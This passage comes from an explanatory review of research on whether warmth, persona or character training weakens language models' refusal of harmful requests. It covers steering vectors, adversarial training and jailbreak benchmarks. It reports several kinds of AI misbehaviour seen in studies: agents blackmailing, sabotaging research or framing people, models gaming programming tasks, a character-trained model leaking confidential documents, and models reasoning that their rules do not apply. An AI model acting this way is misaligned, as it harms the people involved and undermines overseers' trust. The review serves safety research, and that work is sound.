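The studies have no model in common, since Ibrahim and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Cheung and Yang's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was also 20 times higher than the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, and they trained for up to five epochs instead of two. Larger changes to the weights could well erase more of the original safety training.

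The benchmarks also differ. Cheung and Yang's requests include categories such as financial advice and political misinformation, and the original chat models already failed to refuse 37 to 60% of them. Many of these requests are probably close to the point where a model switches from refusing to answering, so a small change in the model would change the score here but might not on AdvBench.

The best-supported explanation is the training data, because Cheung and Yang's results allow a direct comparison. Their first two experiments used the same chat models, plain requests and scoring. Training on EmpatheticDialogues raised the average rate of non-refusal from 45% to 74%, while training on ChatGPT's responses rewritten in a warmer tone left it at about 46%. Warmth training therefore weakened refusal most when the data consisted of emotional conversations between people, and had little effect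 on average when it consisted of an assistant's warmer answers. That fits Ibrahim and colleagues' result, since they used the second kind of data and kept refusals in it.

EmpatheticDialogues is more emotional than the other data, and it also contains little that resembles an assistant refusing a request. This comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

### Fine-tuning without warmth

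Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can refuse harmful requests less often after fine-tuning on data unrelated to warmth. According to Cheung and Yang's summary of the result, fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful output across eleven categories. If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, training on thousands of helpful openings may make a refusal less likely, whether the openings are warm or dry.

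To show that warmth weakens refusal, researchers would need to train another copy of the model on the same conversations in a different tone. Ibrahim and colleagues ran this comparison for accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the responses to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. These cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not explain why the warm models made more mistakes.

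They report no such comparison for AdvBench. But the 2025 version of the study lists how often the models declined to answer the factual and medical questions, based on a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". The table gives the counts for the two models that have a cold version. Each count is out of about 14,000 responses, or 2,675 for the questions about conspiracy theories.

| Model | Questions | Original | Warm | Cold |
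|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Medical | 633 | 50 | 710 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General knowledge | 18 | 80 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Common misconceptions | 184 | 66 | 125 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Conspiracy theories | 67 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical | 32 | 64 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General knowledge | 7 | 93 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Common misconceptions | 266 | 124 | 171 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Conspiracy theories | 1 | 23 | 1 |

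Fine-tuning Llama for warmth made it far less likely to decline medical questions. Fine-tuning alone can't explain this drop, because the version fine-tuned to be cold declined slightly more often than the original. On conspiracy questions, both the warm and cold versions declined far less often than the original, so that drop probably came from fine-tuning in general rather than from warmth.

Qwen doesn't follow the same pattern, since its warm version declined more often on three of the four sets. The counts also depend on wording, because a warm model may express the same caution without calling itself an AI, which the search would miss. The questions are mostly harmless, so the table provides little evidence about dangerous requests, but it shows how a cold control could separate the two causes.

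### Are warmth and compliance separate inside the model?

Cheung and Yang apply a version of the overlap hypothesis to fine-tuning, using a compliance direction instead of the refusal direction. They expected the warmth and compliance directions to be more closely aligned after ordinary warmth training than after their own method.

To get the warmth direction, the researchers compared activations on emotional and neutral conversations. For the compliance direction, they compared harmful requests that Llama had answered to requests it had refused. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two directions at each layer and averaged the middle half of the absolute values.

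| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.846 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Warm responses | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Blunt users, warm responses | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

Their method gave a lower value than ordinary warmth training in three of the four models, but by no more than 0.004. All the values for trained models were close to zero, as they would be for random directions, so the method had hardly any alignment to reduce.

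Training on ordinary warm conversations lowered the cosine in every model. This contradicts part of Cheung and Yang's explanation, that such conversations strengthen the link between warmth and compliance. In Qwen, the cosine halved while the non-refusal rate on plain requests rose from 40% to 49%. The cosine's absolute value also doesn't show whether the warmth direction points towards compliance or away from it. Cheung and Yang call this evidence exploratory, and it neither confirms nor rules out their explanation.

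In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found vectors in the model's activations for emotions such as happiness, love, calm and desperation, and used them to steer it. The vectors for positive emotions were linked to sycophancy, and suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher. The desperation vector was linked to blackmail and to cheating on tasks. These results do not directly measure refusal of harmful requests.

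An independent follow-up study on Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B tested whether approval-seeking explains the link between positive emotion and sycophancy. It used one vector for happiness, love and pride, and another for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Steering with either vector made the models more sycophantic. In Qwen, the approval-seeking vector raised the share of sycophantic answers from about 20% to about 80%.

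The next step was to subtract from each vector its component along the other, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues did to remove the refusal component from their steering vectors. After the subtraction, the positive-emotion vector still raised sycophancy, but the approval-seeking vector did not. Under the approval-seeking vector, Qwen's sycophancy stayed at about 18%, close to its normal level, and its answers remained warm. Approval-seeking therefore seems to raise sycophancy through what it shares with positive emotion. The result also means that steering can keep a model warm without making it more sycophantic.

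These tests used false or doubtful claims, such as pseudoscience and bad business ideas. The judge could label an answer as a refusal, but the prompts did not ask for harmful help, so the results don't measure how often the models refuse harmful requests, as AdvBench does. Sycophancy is a poor substitute for that measure, because in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments warmth training clearly increased sycophancy, but the models still refused AdvBench requests as often as before.

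### Training a model to refuse warmly

A developer can train a model on warm refusals instead of training it for warmth alone. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) did this in *PSYCHOSAFE* for five subjects: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They wrote 14 example answers based on methods from crisis support and counselling, and paired them with 8,019 prompts from existing safety datasets. Each answer declines gently, suggests a calming or reflective step, points to a helpline or other service, and ends with a supportive remark.

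They tried to get Qwen3.5-27B to respond like this with a system prompt that described the method and, separately, by fine-tuning it on about 7,000 of the pairs. On 500 new prompts about the same five subjects, the original model refused 90.6%, the prompted model 96.0% and the fine-tuned model 100%. But the fine-tuned model's answers were less relevant to the user's situation than the original's. It tended to repeat the same crisis response, sometimes to people who had asked a factual question or were themselves victims.

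Barmina and colleagues then tested refusal more widely, using SORRY-Bench and XSTest. They removed 37 SORRY-Bench requests that also appeared in the training data and used the remaining 403 both as written and in 19 reworded forms, including persuasion, slang, ciphers and translations. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | SORRY-Bench, complied | SORRY-Bench reworded, complied | XSTest harmful, refused | XSTest harmless, refused |
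|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.1 | 25.4 | 59.0 | 13.2 |
| Supportive system prompt | 13.6 | 19.0 | 78.5 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 3.6 |

The supportive system prompt made the model more cautious in general. The model complied with fewer harmful requests but also refused nearly twice as many harmless ones. On the plain SORRY-Bench requests, the supportive prompt did no better than a one-line prompt calling the model a helpful assistant, with which the model complied with 13.2% of requests.

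The fine-tuned model complied with none of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench but refused only 17% of those in XSTest. Barmina and colleagues conclude that it learned to refuse within the five subjects and treats other requests as outside its scope. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the SORRY-Bench result, because many of the benchmark's topics are far from those five and the model still complied with none of the requests.

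Errors by the judge could also produce this pattern. The judge, a small language model called Qwen2.5-7B, sorted the XSTest answers into compliance, refusal and partial refusal, and it may have counted long, supportive refusals as compliance. If it missed about 70% of refusals, the measured refusal rate would fall by about 70% on both harmful and harmless prompts, which is close to the actual falls of 71% and 73%. The low refusal rate on harmless prompts is also surprising in a model that gave crisis responses to people with ordinary questions. People would need to read a sample of the XSTest answers to find out whether the model refused less often or the judge misclassified its refusals.

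## Does training for good character make a model harder to misuse?

Character training changes the content of a model's answers as well as their tone, while warmth training like that of Ibrahim and colleagues is meant to change only the tone. In character training, the developer writes down what the model should value, and sometimes why, and then trains it on answers that follow from those values. For example, if someone asks for help reading a partner's private messages, a model trained only for tone might decline more gently. A character-trained model should also learn the reason for declining, which is that the partner hasn't agreed, and it could apply that reason to requests its training never covered.

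If training for good character makes a model harder to misuse, it should lower the attack success rate (ASR) even when the training data contain few harmful requests. But most studies of character training don't measure ASR. They measure whether the character lasts or whether the model behaves well when nobody asks it to do harm.

### From a written constitution to a character

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish full details of their character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version in *Open Character Training*, and the answers about steroids that Lambert reproduces come from their models. The researchers trained small chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families to take on 11 personas. These include a loving assistant that cares about all living beings and a "flourishing" one that puts the good of humanity first. Others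 are sarcastic, poetic or sycophantic, and one is a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

For each persona, the researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution, for instance, describes an assistant that teases people gently and jokes about its own imperfections.

The next stage is distillation, in which a larger model teaches the small one. The larger model reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without seeing the constitution. The researchers then train the small model to prefer the larger model's answer, $y^+$, to its own, $y^-$. They use direct preference optimisation, which for a question $x$ minimises

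$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model in training gives an answer, $p_0$ is the probability it gave before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training has made the in-character answer three times as likely as before and the old answer half as likely, the bracket equals log 3 + log 2, or about 1.79, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.61. The researchers add two smaller terms to keep the training stable and help it generalise.

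In the last stage, introspection, the distilled model writes its own training data. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts for self-reflection, such as one for a long biography of its character and beliefs, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune the model on all 12,000 texts to teach it details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

### A persona can survive without refusing harm

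Maiya and colleagues tested how well each persona withstood attempts to break it. They gave each model 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier predicted from each answer which of the 11 personas the model had. On average, it identified the persona most often in character-trained models. Models given a persona by a system prompt often reverted to the ordinary assistant. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

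In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual way, and the trained model then continued the conversation. After distillation alone, the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. With introspection added, it rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

Both tests measure whether the persona survives, not whether the model refuses harmful requests. The saboteur passes if it remains a saboteur under pressure, which makes it more dangerous than a model that drops the persona. A loving model that reverts to the standard assistant fails, but it would probably still refuse a harmful request. A model can also keep its persona and still cause harm, as when one of Cheung and Yang's warm models gave harmful advice in a supportive tone.

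Maiya and colleagues report that character training has little or no effect on general abilities, except when training the saboteur persona. Most of their scores support this, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. These drops are too large to be due to chance.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on whether a model learns more from reasons than from good examples. The researchers tested Claude as an agent in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

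The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in situations very similar to the test, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice lowered it to about 3%, and more of this data lowered it to about 1%. A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as the larger set of 85 million, even though it looked much less like the test. In the smaller dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The most important step in making it was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

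Training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well.

These results support the idea that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct generalises better than showing it examples. But the tests measure what a model does when it faces a dilemma itself, and a model that never blackmails anyone may still help a user do so. Comparing older and newer Claude models wouldn't settle whether character training makes misuse harder, because Anthropic changed other parts of its safety training at the same time.

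OpenAI's evidence is more directly relevant to misuse. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for 15 traits, including honesty, fairness, caution about risk and openness to correction. Conversations for training these traits made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data. A baseline model received the same amount of training, but only on ordinary data.

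The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. The model improved on AgentHarm, which tests whether models will use tools to carry out harmful tasks. The researchers also report that prompts meant to bring out harmful behaviour worked less well on this model, and that it kept more of its good behaviour after they fine-tuned it to give unsafe medical answers.

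In a second version, the conversations again made up 5% of the data, but all of them were about health. This version beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, so the model learned more than the right response to each subject.

The comparison shows that the added 5% made the difference, but it doesn't establish that character was the cause. Some of the conversations included adversarial framing, and each came with a list of failures that a good answer should avoid, so this was partly ordinary safety training. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that further work must isolate the sources of the greater resistance. Neither company's report isolates the effect of character on refusal or on resistance to jailbreaks.

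### Adversarial training on personality statements

A cleaner test would train a model only on character, with no harmful requests, and then attack it. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) set out to do this in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They train a model to respond to each of 66 short statements from personality questionnaires with "I do not agree with this statement". The statements describe low conscientiousness, low agreeableness or low emotional stability, such as "I insult people" or "I leave things unfinished".

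The method builds on latent adversarial training, in which an attacker inside the training process interferes with the model's activations. Like activation steering, it adds a vector to the residual stream. But it searches for the worst possible vector for each example instead of using a fixed one. For a statement $x$, it looks for the vector $\delta$, no longer than a limit $\epsilon$, that makes the wrong answer $y^-$ (agreement) most likely:

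$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \log p(y^- \mid x, \delta)$$

The researchers then adjust the model's weights so that it gives the right answer $y^+$ despite this vector, by minimising

$$L = -\log p(y^+ \mid x, \delta^*)$$

In the two-number model, if a statement's activation lies 2 units from the point where disagreement turns into agreement, an attacker who can move it up to 6 units can easily push it across. Training increases the distance until a 6-unit push no longer works. In the experiments, each training step has 16 rounds of improving the attack and 4 updates to the model. The attacker can change the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and four later layers. A full run takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

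Merzouk and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in this way and tested them on HarmBench with plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Two of the jailbreaks search for text that makes compliance more likely, two have another model rewrite the request until it works, and one uses evolving templates. On Qwen, the ASR fell to zero or close to it in nearly all of these tests after 30 training steps, and scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. On Llama, the ASR also fell substantially, although standard latent adversarial training did slightly better against some attacks. That method used 4,947 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 75 times as many examples as Merzouk and colleagues used, and a further 165,297 harmless prompts to preserve the model's abilities.

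Mistral had much weaker safety training to begin with. The table gives its ASR in percent before and after eight training steps.

| Requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79 | 33 |
| Search for strings (GCG) | 78 | 3 |
| Search for strings (AutoPrompt) | 74 | 1 |
| Templates (AutoDAN) | 81 | 1 |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 73 | 25 |
| Rewriting (TAP) | 68 | 17 |

The average reduction of 82% overstates the protection. After training, plain requests still succeeded a third of the time, more often than any attack, so a user who wanted harmful help would do best to ask directly. The attacks hardly helped before training either, because Mistral already complied with 79% of plain requests. The results are therefore better evidence that the model became less compliant than that it became resistant to jailbreaks.

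Mistral's MMLU score stayed at 61%, but its score on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 68% to 59%.

### What lowered the attack success rate?

The training prompt ended by telling the model that it could decline any question that conflicted with its values, and gave it a sentence to use. This was the only text in the training that resembled a refusal, so it might have taught the model to refuse in general. Merzouk and colleagues retrained Qwen without this text. The ASR on plain requests was 4% and the model kept its abilities, so the permission to decline does not explain the result. They report no jailbreak figures for this version.

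The training could still have made the model more reluctant to answer any prompt. To check, the researchers gave Qwen 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The original model refused 53% of them, the model trained on personality statements refused 66%, and the one given standard latent adversarial training refused 99%. The new method is clearly the better of the two defences by this measure, but it still reduced the share of prompts answered from 47% to 34%, a loss of more than a quarter of the useful answers.

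Other versions of the training cast doubt on the role of good character. In one, the researchers trained the model to have a bad character by reversing the answers, so it learned to agree with "I insult people" and disagree with "I love to help others". In another, they used traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests and sociability, and in a third they paired statements and answers at random. All three eventually brought the ASR on plain requests down to 5% or less.

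Those versions badly damaged the model's general knowledge, and a damaged model may fail to give usable harmful help. At an ASR of about 5%, the main version scored at least 19% higher than any of the others on a short form of MMLU. Teaching good character did not by itself preserve ability, since a version that taught the same character using both positive and negative statements, with the correct answers, also lost much more ability than the main one.

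Unlike that version, the main version uses the same answer throughout, so the model only has to learn to disagree, which is close to refusing. Merzouk and colleagues propose a similar account, in which disagreement is a narrow change that interferes less with the model's abilities, but they present it as an untested interpretation. The version with unrelated traits would help to test it if every answer there was also a disagreement, but they don't specify this. They also don't report measuring whether the trained models became kinder or more conscientious. The method appears to make small models refuse more harmful requests with modest drawbacks, but the evidence that it works through personality is weak.

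### Rewarding a character-trained model for harmful answers

Training after character training can reward the opposite behaviour, for instance because the system that scores answers is flawed. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied this with gpt-oss-20b. They gave it a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They included the last two because the original model lacks these preferences, which makes it easy to see whether the training worked. It did, and the trained models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company.

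The researchers wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. One gives no reasons, one says that the rules apply because the constitution assigns them, and one derives four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. Training used documents about the constitution, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers only when the request was reworded in a particular style. The table shows the percentage of 313 reworded StrongREJECT requests that received a seriously harmful answer.

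| Model | Before | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.1 | 82 | 92 |
| Character-trained, three constitutions | at most 1.4 | 60 | 85–91 |
| Character-trained, no rule against harm | at most 0.7 | 59 | not given |

The first column is the most relevant to ordinary misuse, since few attackers control a model's training. Neither the original nor the character-trained models gave harmful answers to plain requests, but character training reduced harmful answers to reworded requests from about 25 of the 313 to 4 or fewer. It also slowed the effect of the harmful training, but by the end of that training the difference had almost disappeared.

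Continuing to reward following the constitution on some prompts slowed the change further. Under this mixed reward, gpt-oss-20b reached 67% by the halfway point, while six runs that started from character-trained models were at 16 to 32%. By the end, those six runs had reached 57 to 73%.

### Where the resistance comes from

For the last row of the table, Khursheed and colleagues took the constitution that gives no reasons, removed its rule against harm, and repeated the character training. The resulting model was as safe as the others before the harmful training, and that training took effect about as slowly. The resistance therefore doesn't come specifically from the model having learned that it should avoid harm.

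It might come from broader good character. A model that learns to be honest and never to game an evaluation may also become less willing to help with crime. This would fit OpenAI's finding that training traits only in conversations about health improved behaviour elsewhere.

The character-trained models may instead have been slower to learn to give harmful answers because they gave fewer of them at the start. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. If a model gives a harmful answer in 8% of attempts, the probability of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. At 1%, it is about 10%, so the model gets fewer early rewards for harmful answers. The starting rate might be lower because of the values in the constitution, or because several stages of further training on carefully filtered answers would lower it whatever the constitution said. Training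 a model in the same three stages on a constitution unrelated to ethics, such as one only about cheese, would distinguish these explanations.

The reasons behind the rules made little difference. Halfway through training, the three constitutions gave average rates of 55 to 64%. This seems to conflict with the Anthropic experiments, in which explaining the ethics of a choice helped a great deal, but those experiments tested new situations, while the training in this study directly rewarded breaking the rule. The study also used only one model and trained it once on each constitution, and one of the reasons it tested, loyalty to a country, is an odd one for refusing to help a criminal.

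The character-trained models retained their rules, but by the end, 92% of their harmful answers came after written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b. One model dismissed the object a user asked about as "just a small weapon". Reminding the models of their constitution lowered the rate of harmful answers, but most of the effect remained. A monitor could look for such arguments in a model's reasoning, at least as long as the model writes them down.

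The effects of character training also lasted better in behaviour that the harmful training did not reward. After that training, gpt-oss-20b lied more often on an honesty test, while the character-trained models barely changed. When the researchers instead rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the character-trained models also learned to cheat on those tasks, but they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on unrelated text tasks.

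Character training also increased harmful actions before any harmful training took place. In fictional agent tasks similar to Anthropic's, the original gpt-oss-20b took a harmful action in 2.4% of cases. The rate was 6.5% for the model whose constitution gave no reasons and 9.6% for the one whose rules applied because the constitution assigned them. In one case, a character-trained model was instructed in its system prompt to serve a country's interests and sent confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model had declined to do.

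## Can a trait be changed without loosening refusal?

Many models already score high on kindness, and fine-tuning them on friendly conversations tends to make them more sycophantic. A developer who wants a kinder model could therefore try to prevent that sycophancy instead of adding kindness. If the developer does need to add a trait, correcting the steering vector or constraining the fine-tuning may keep refusal unchanged.

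### Supplying a bad trait during training

Anthropic describes two ways of using a persona vector against an unwanted trait. In the first, researchers fine-tune a model as usual and then subtract the vector while the model runs. This suppressed the traits but made the model less capable. Chen and colleagues introduced the second, preventative steering, in 2025. Researchers add the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine.

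The method assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights only as much as the training data require. Suppose a model has to move its activations 2 units along the sycophancy direction to fit data containing flattering answers. Without steering, fine-tuning changes the weights enough to produce the whole shift. If the researchers add a steering vector that supplies 1.5 units during training, the weight changes need to produce only the other 0.5, and only that 0.5-unit shift remains when the researchers remove the vector.

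In Anthropic's experiments, preventative steering kept models from picking up bad traits and barely lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. MMLU does not measure refusal, so Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested three models on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the harmful prompts in XSTest. They fine-tuned each model on data that induce either hallucination or sycophancy, and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Strength 0 is ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the trait scores to 89–100%. The table gives the trait score at the highest strength and the change in attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, both in percent.

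| Model | Training data | Trait score at strength 3 | ASR, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |

The side effects were mostly favourable. With the hallucination data, preventative steering lowered the ASR by 39 to 85 points, although the models still hallucinated most of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had weakened refusal and that steering counteracted this. A model that learns to answer questions it knows nothing about may also learn to answer questions it should decline. If the hallucination vector includes some of that willingness, adding the vector during training would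 mean the weights need not change to produce it. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they give no ASR for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the original refusal remained.

The paper singles out sycophancy on Llama as the exception because the attack success rate rose by almost half. But the reported HarmBench percentages fit a test of 159 requests, which would make the rise 13 harmful answers to 19, and that could easily be chance. Steering against sycophancy had a larger setback on Qwen2.5-14B, where compliance with XSTest's harmful prompts rose from 42% to 59%, although the StrongREJECT score improved by falling from 67% to 61%. The benchmarks also gave different results after hallucination steering. Both Qwen models had attack success rates near zero on HarmBench but still complied with about 25 to 43% of XSTest's harmful prompts.

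Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The large drops with the hallucination data are probably real because they appeared in all three models, but the small changes with the sycophancy data may be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors at inference time. Trait scores fell below 6%, and the text stayed coherent except for hallucination on Llama, where the coherence score fell to 40%. The comparison gives inference-time steering an advantage, because they applied it to the original models, whose trait scores started at only 4 to 34%. They also didn't run safety benchmarks on it, so we can't tell from the audit which method is better for refusal.

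### Correcting a steering vector

Preventative steering helps only a developer who is about to fine-tune. For steering a finished model, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tried subtracting the refusal direction from the trait vector, but this did not fully restore safety. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead search for the single direction whose removal best protects refusal. They subtract it from the trait vector, then rescale the result to the original length.

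The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it using three sets of prompts. On harmful requests, some of them with an attack added, it compares the steered model with the unsteered one over the first four tokens of the answer and rewards a higher probability of typical refusal words such as "cannot". On harmless requests that sound dangerous, it penalises any rise in the same probability. On prompts that bring out the intended trait, it penalises differences between the answers produced by the corrected vector and those produced by the original. The combined quantity to minimise is

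$$L = L_{\text{safety}} + \lambda_e\,(L_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e) + \lambda_f\,(L_{\text{false}} - \varepsilon_f)$$

Here $\varepsilon_e$ is the largest acceptable loss of the trait, and $\varepsilon_f$ is the largest acceptable increase in false refusal. The weights $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_f$ each rise while their limit is exceeded and fall once it is met, so the researchers don't have to set them by hand for each vector. A search takes about 90 minutes on one GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

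Li and Kasneci tested vectors for acceptance of correction, power-seeking and self-awareness on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They sent the requests on their own and with six attacks, three of which the search had not used. The table gives the ASR in percent at strength 1, first averaged over vectors and attacks, then for the worst combination.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
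|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Refusal direction subtracted | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Corrected vector | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

Subtracting the refusal direction undid 45% of the average increase on Qwen2.5-14B but only about 15% on the other two models. The corrected vectors undid nearly all of it on Llama and brought both Qwen models below their unsteered level. They also worked against the three unfamiliar attacks.

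The correction mostly preserved the intended changes in traits. A language model scored the steered answers for each trait, and the corrected vectors produced 105% of the original change on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. The false refusal rate stayed within 1.5 points of the unsteered model's rate on ordinary instructions and within 3.2 points on XSTest. On Llama, however, the original vectors had reduced false refusals on XSTest by 2 to 6 points at positive strength, and the correction removed most of that reduction.

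Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped them for one of the Llama vectors, the attack success rate fell slightly below the unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the trait score fell below its starting value. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would have chosen this vector.

Li and Kasneci report that the corrected vectors never raised the ASR by more than 5 points, but this is true only of their averages over the three traits. For the trait "acceptance of correction", the corrected vector raised Llama's ASR by 12.5 points under one attack at strength 1.5, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

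### Why one direction was enough

Refusal seems to involve several directions, so removing only one might not be enough. Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight directions from the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing two lowered the ASR to 8.7 points below the unsteered level, compared with 6.8 points for removing one, but it reduced the gain in the trait by more than half. Removing four or eight was no better than removing one on any measure. They conclude that the larger corrections remove part of the trait itself.

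For any set of directions removed from one fixed vector, there is a single direction whose removal gives the same result. Suppose a trait vector is $(-3, -2, 4)$ and the first two components both affect refusal. Subtracting both leaves $(0, 0, 4)$, and so does removing the single direction along $(-3, -2, 0)$. The simplest search could therefore have found anything that the searches with more directions could, and the differences between them come from how well each search went. The result is thus consistent with the evidence that refusal has several dimensions.

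The same geometry weakens the claim in Li and Kasneci's title that the loss of safety is "separable". Removing one direction from a vector and then rescaling it can produce any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees from the original. The search may therefore have removed a harmful component, or it may have found a different vector that produces the trait and also encourages refusal. The second possibility fits the Qwen results, where the ASR fell below the unsteered level. The distinction hardly matters to a developer as long as the model keeps the trait and still answers harmless requests.

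The experiment also shows that a steering vector's length alone can't explain why steering weakens refusal. On Llama, the original vectors raised the ASR under most attacks at both 1.5 and −1.5, as they might if any vector of that length disturbed the model. But the corrected vectors, which have the same length, barely raised the ASR under any attack at −1.5.

None of the tested vectors was for a prosocial trait. Sycophancy comes closest, and Li and Kasneci tested it on Qwen2.5-7B. The original vector raised the average ASR by 10.6 points, while the corrected one lowered it by 5.5. But the original vector had raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 10, so there was almost no effect to preserve. As a shortcut, they also tried subtracting the average of the directions found for the other three traits, but the ASR was still 4.7 points above the unsteered level, so each new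 vector probably needs its own search.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes for warmth can try to protect refusal through the training data, for example by pairing blunt users with warm answers. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) instead restricts what the training can change inside the model. At each chosen layer of the original model, it first finds a small set of refusal directions, the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues described. It then freezes the model's weights and trains small add-on modules that edit the activations as the model runs.

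Without a restriction, these edits can move activations along the refusal directions whenever that helps with the task. RefusalGuard adds a penalty for such movement:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is an activation before the edit and $\tilde h$ is the same activation after it. $P$ keeps only the part of the edit along the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the residual stream had only two numbers and the first measured refusal, an edit of (−1, 2) would incur a penalty of $\lambda$ and an edit of (0, 2) would incur none. Training can still change activations in any direction at right angles to the refusal directions.

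The table shows results after training on harmless data from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical questions) and OpenOrca (general instructions). The baseline is LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights. Each ASR is a range over AdvBench, JailbreakBench and DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

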